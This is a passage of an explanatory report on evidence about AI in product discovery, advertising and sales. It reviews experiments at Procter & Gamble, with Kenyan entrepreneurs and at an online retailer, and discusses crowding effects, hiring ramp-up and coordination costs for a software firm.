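A simulation can make this kind of mistake and still get the total right. Suppose 40% of large clinics and 40% of small ones would buy reminders, but the simulation puts the shares at 60% and 20%. If half the clinics are large, the simulated total is 40%, which is correct, but the firm would wrongly aim its sales pitch at large clinics. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, distinguish two sources of error. If the simulated panel has the wrong mix of customers, the firm can often correct the estimate by giving some groups more weight. But if simulated customers answer differently from real customers of the same kind, as in this example,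 reweighting doesn't help and the firm needs real answers to correct the estimate.

Some errors have shrunk as models improved. According to Tigre and Souto, one study found that GPT-3.5 overestimated about threefold what people would pay for a projector built into a laptop, while the newer GPT-4o came close to the human figure. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends simulated consumers for finding ideas and piloting a study cheaply, but not for estimating how common a view is. The dental firm could use them to find confusing interview questions before it interviews any clinics.

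### Product ideas and business judgment

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports a field experiment at the household goods company Procter & Gamble. In 2024, 791 of its staff spent a day on real product problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, each with one commercial specialist and one research specialist, and with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each person or pair wrote five ideas, picked one and developed it. Expert judges scored the results without knowing who had used AI.

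| | Average quality, in standard deviations | Share in the top 10% of all solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 0 (baseline) | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

On average, one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. This saves labor and some of the wait for meetings between commercial and research staff, which Procter & Gamble's executives had complained were hard to schedule.

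But AI didn't help people choose among their ideas. Pairs without AI picked the best of their five ideas about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time. Choosing at random would succeed 20% of the time. The AI users still ended up with better solutions because all their ideas were better. Their write-ups were also more than twice as long, so managers would have more to read. People already often skip parts of long AI-written specifications.

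No customer saw any of these products during the experiment. Expert scores are a weak substitute for customers' reactions, because Microsoft's staff and others were bad at guessing the results of A/B tests.

Otis, Clarke and colleagues did measure business results, in a five-month experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They gave a randomly chosen group a GPT-4 assistant that answered business questions. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. Owners who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%.

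Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the difference seems to come from which advice they followed. If this also holds in software firms, AI would help most where product decisions are already good, and a firm whose bottleneck is poor judgment might ship bad ideas faster. The result may not apply to software firms, though, because running a small shop in Kenya is very different from managing a software product, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

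### Advertising and selling

In most advertising experiments, AI-made ads get more clicks from real people than human-made ones. In a live Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company, 0.98% of viewers clicked on ads with AI-made images and 0.65% on ads with a professional designer's images, according to INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign*. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* describes a study in which ads made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than those by human experts. The gain may depend on viewers not knowing that AI was involved. In the same study's field test, ads labeled as involving AI had a click rate about 31.5% lower than unlabeled human-made ads, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*.

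Other results are less favorable. The advertising company Taboola commissioned a study of hundreds of thousands of ads on its own platform (summarized in AdNews' *Study*, 2026). AI-made ads had a click rate of 0.76%, compared with 0.65% for human-made ads, but the two performed about equally under the researchers' strictest controls. Netzer's *AI in disguise*, a slide deck on what appears to be the same study, describes the design as a quasi-experiment, which is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. Peruta's *Research* (2026), a Harvard Business Review article, reports that in a study of 3,000 American consumers, AI-made ads did worse even when people couldn't tell which ads were AI-made.

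A firm that produces more ads still has to find out which ones work. In the main experiment of *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), 50 ads competed for a live audience. AI had refined all of the top six, and the best of these got 45.1% more engagement than the best human-written ad. But the ad that the study's prediction model had scored highest came 43rd. The advertiser still had to show the ads to real people and wait for their reactions.

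The strongest evidence on sales comes from *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). In 2023 and 2024, a large international online retailer tested AI in seven parts of its business, randomly choosing which shoppers or products would get it. The researchers had detailed sales data for five of the seven.

| Use of AI | What it replaced or added to | Change in sales |
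|---|---|---|
| Answering questions before a purchase | An automatic notice that no one was available | +16.3% |
| Interpreting searches in three languages | Basic translation | +2.9% |
| Writing product descriptions | Human-written descriptions, or none | +2.1% |
| Writing marketing messages for phones | About 2,000 human-written messages | +1.6%, not significant |
| Rewriting titles for Google ads | The sellers' own titles | −4.5%, not significant |

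The biggest gain came from answering shoppers' questions without a wait, before they lost interest. Part of that gain reflects how poor the earlier service was. In a follow-up comparison, shoppers who got AI help with a human as backup spent 11.5% more than those served only by humans, though that estimate is less certain.

Producing more material had a much smaller effect. The AI wrote nearly 2.7 million different marketing messages, more than a thousand times as many as the staff had written. The share of shoppers who bought something rose by 3%, from a very low base, and total sales didn't rise significantly. Only about 40% of the shoppers in the AI group got AI-written messages, so the full effect may be larger.

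A software firm that sells to large organizations faces different delays. The average purchase in the question-answering experiment was about $27, and nobody had to approve it. Before a chain of clinics buys reminder software, its security staff have to review it and its managers have to trust that the vendor will fix problems. AI might help the vendor answer a security questionnaire the same day, which would remove the vendor's share of the delay. None of these experiments tests whether the customer would then decide sooner.

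### When every firm sends more

A marketing experiment can also overstate what an industry would gain, because vendors compete for the same readers. Suppose ten vendors each send a clinic manager one message a month, and the manager reads two of them at random. Each vendor then gets an average of 0.2 messages read a month. If only the dental firm doubles its messages, it sends two of the 11, and its average rises to 2 × 2/11, or 0.36, a gain of 82%. If all ten vendors double their messages, each sends two of 20, and the average returns to 0.2. Every vendor is then paying for twice as many messages, and the manager may start ignoring them all.

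Fang and colleagues acknowledge that industry-wide adoption of AI could offset the gains they found. Their experiments couldn't detect this because they ran at one retailer and, by their estimate, reached less than 3% of its active shoppers. A better test would give AI tools to every seller in some product categories and to none in others, then compare total sales.

Not all the gains would cancel out. Better search helps shoppers find the right product even if every store improves its search. The dental firm's receptionists would also benefit from quick, correct answers to support questions, whatever its rivals did. Crowding is mainly a problem for unsolicited messages, though it may also be one for new apps in an app store.

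### Adding people instead

A firm can also expand product and sales work by hiring, but new employees take time to become useful. If a salesperson's output rises evenly from nothing to normal over *r* months, and they stay for *T* months, their average output over the whole period is

1 − *r*/(2*T*)

of an experienced person's. With *r* at 6 and *T* at 24, that is 87.5%, so the firm needs eight salespeople to do the work of seven experienced ones. The delay is worse at first. In their first three months, four new salespeople together sell about as much as one experienced colleague, and someone has to spend time training them. The six months is an assumption, and a complicated product could take much longer. A product manager may also need longer than a salesperson, because it can take a year to find out whether a product decision was right.

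AI may shorten the learning period for some tasks. At Procter & Gamble, staff who rarely worked on new products but used AI on their own did about as well as pairs without AI that included someone who regularly did such work. But unlike new hires, most of them had been at the company for years and knew its customers. The Kenyan results also suggest that people still need judgment to know which AI advice to follow.

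More people also need more coordination. Fred Brooks warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because a group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk. Eight engineers and one product manager make 36 pairs, and a second product manager raises that to 45. Most pairs don't need to talk every week, so the count exaggerates the coordination needed, but the two product managers do have to agree on what to build.

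In the Procter & Gamble experiment, a pair with AI had a 15.0% chance of producing a top-10% solution, and one person with AI had a 7.7% chance. If their results were independent, two people working separately with AI would have a 14.8% chance (1 − 0.923²) of producing at least one. On this measure, coordinating gained the pair almost nothing, though someone would still have to choose between the two separate solutions.

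### What happens when everything speeds up

None of the experiments above follows a whole software firm from its first customer interviews to renewals. Fang and colleagues come closest to studying a whole business, but they tested seven uses of AI separately, with almost no overlap between the groups of shoppers. Their results don't show whether the gains would add up if the retailer used all seven at once.

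A software company with many products could test whether AI also speeds up product and go-to-market work by giving a random half of its product teams AI tools for discovery, marketing and sales, while all the teams kept their coding agents. It would compare how many of each group's features customers still used a year later, and how much revenue those features brought in. If the teams with the extra tools shipped more features but customers didn't use more of them, the remaining limit would probably be the teams' judgment or the customers' time.
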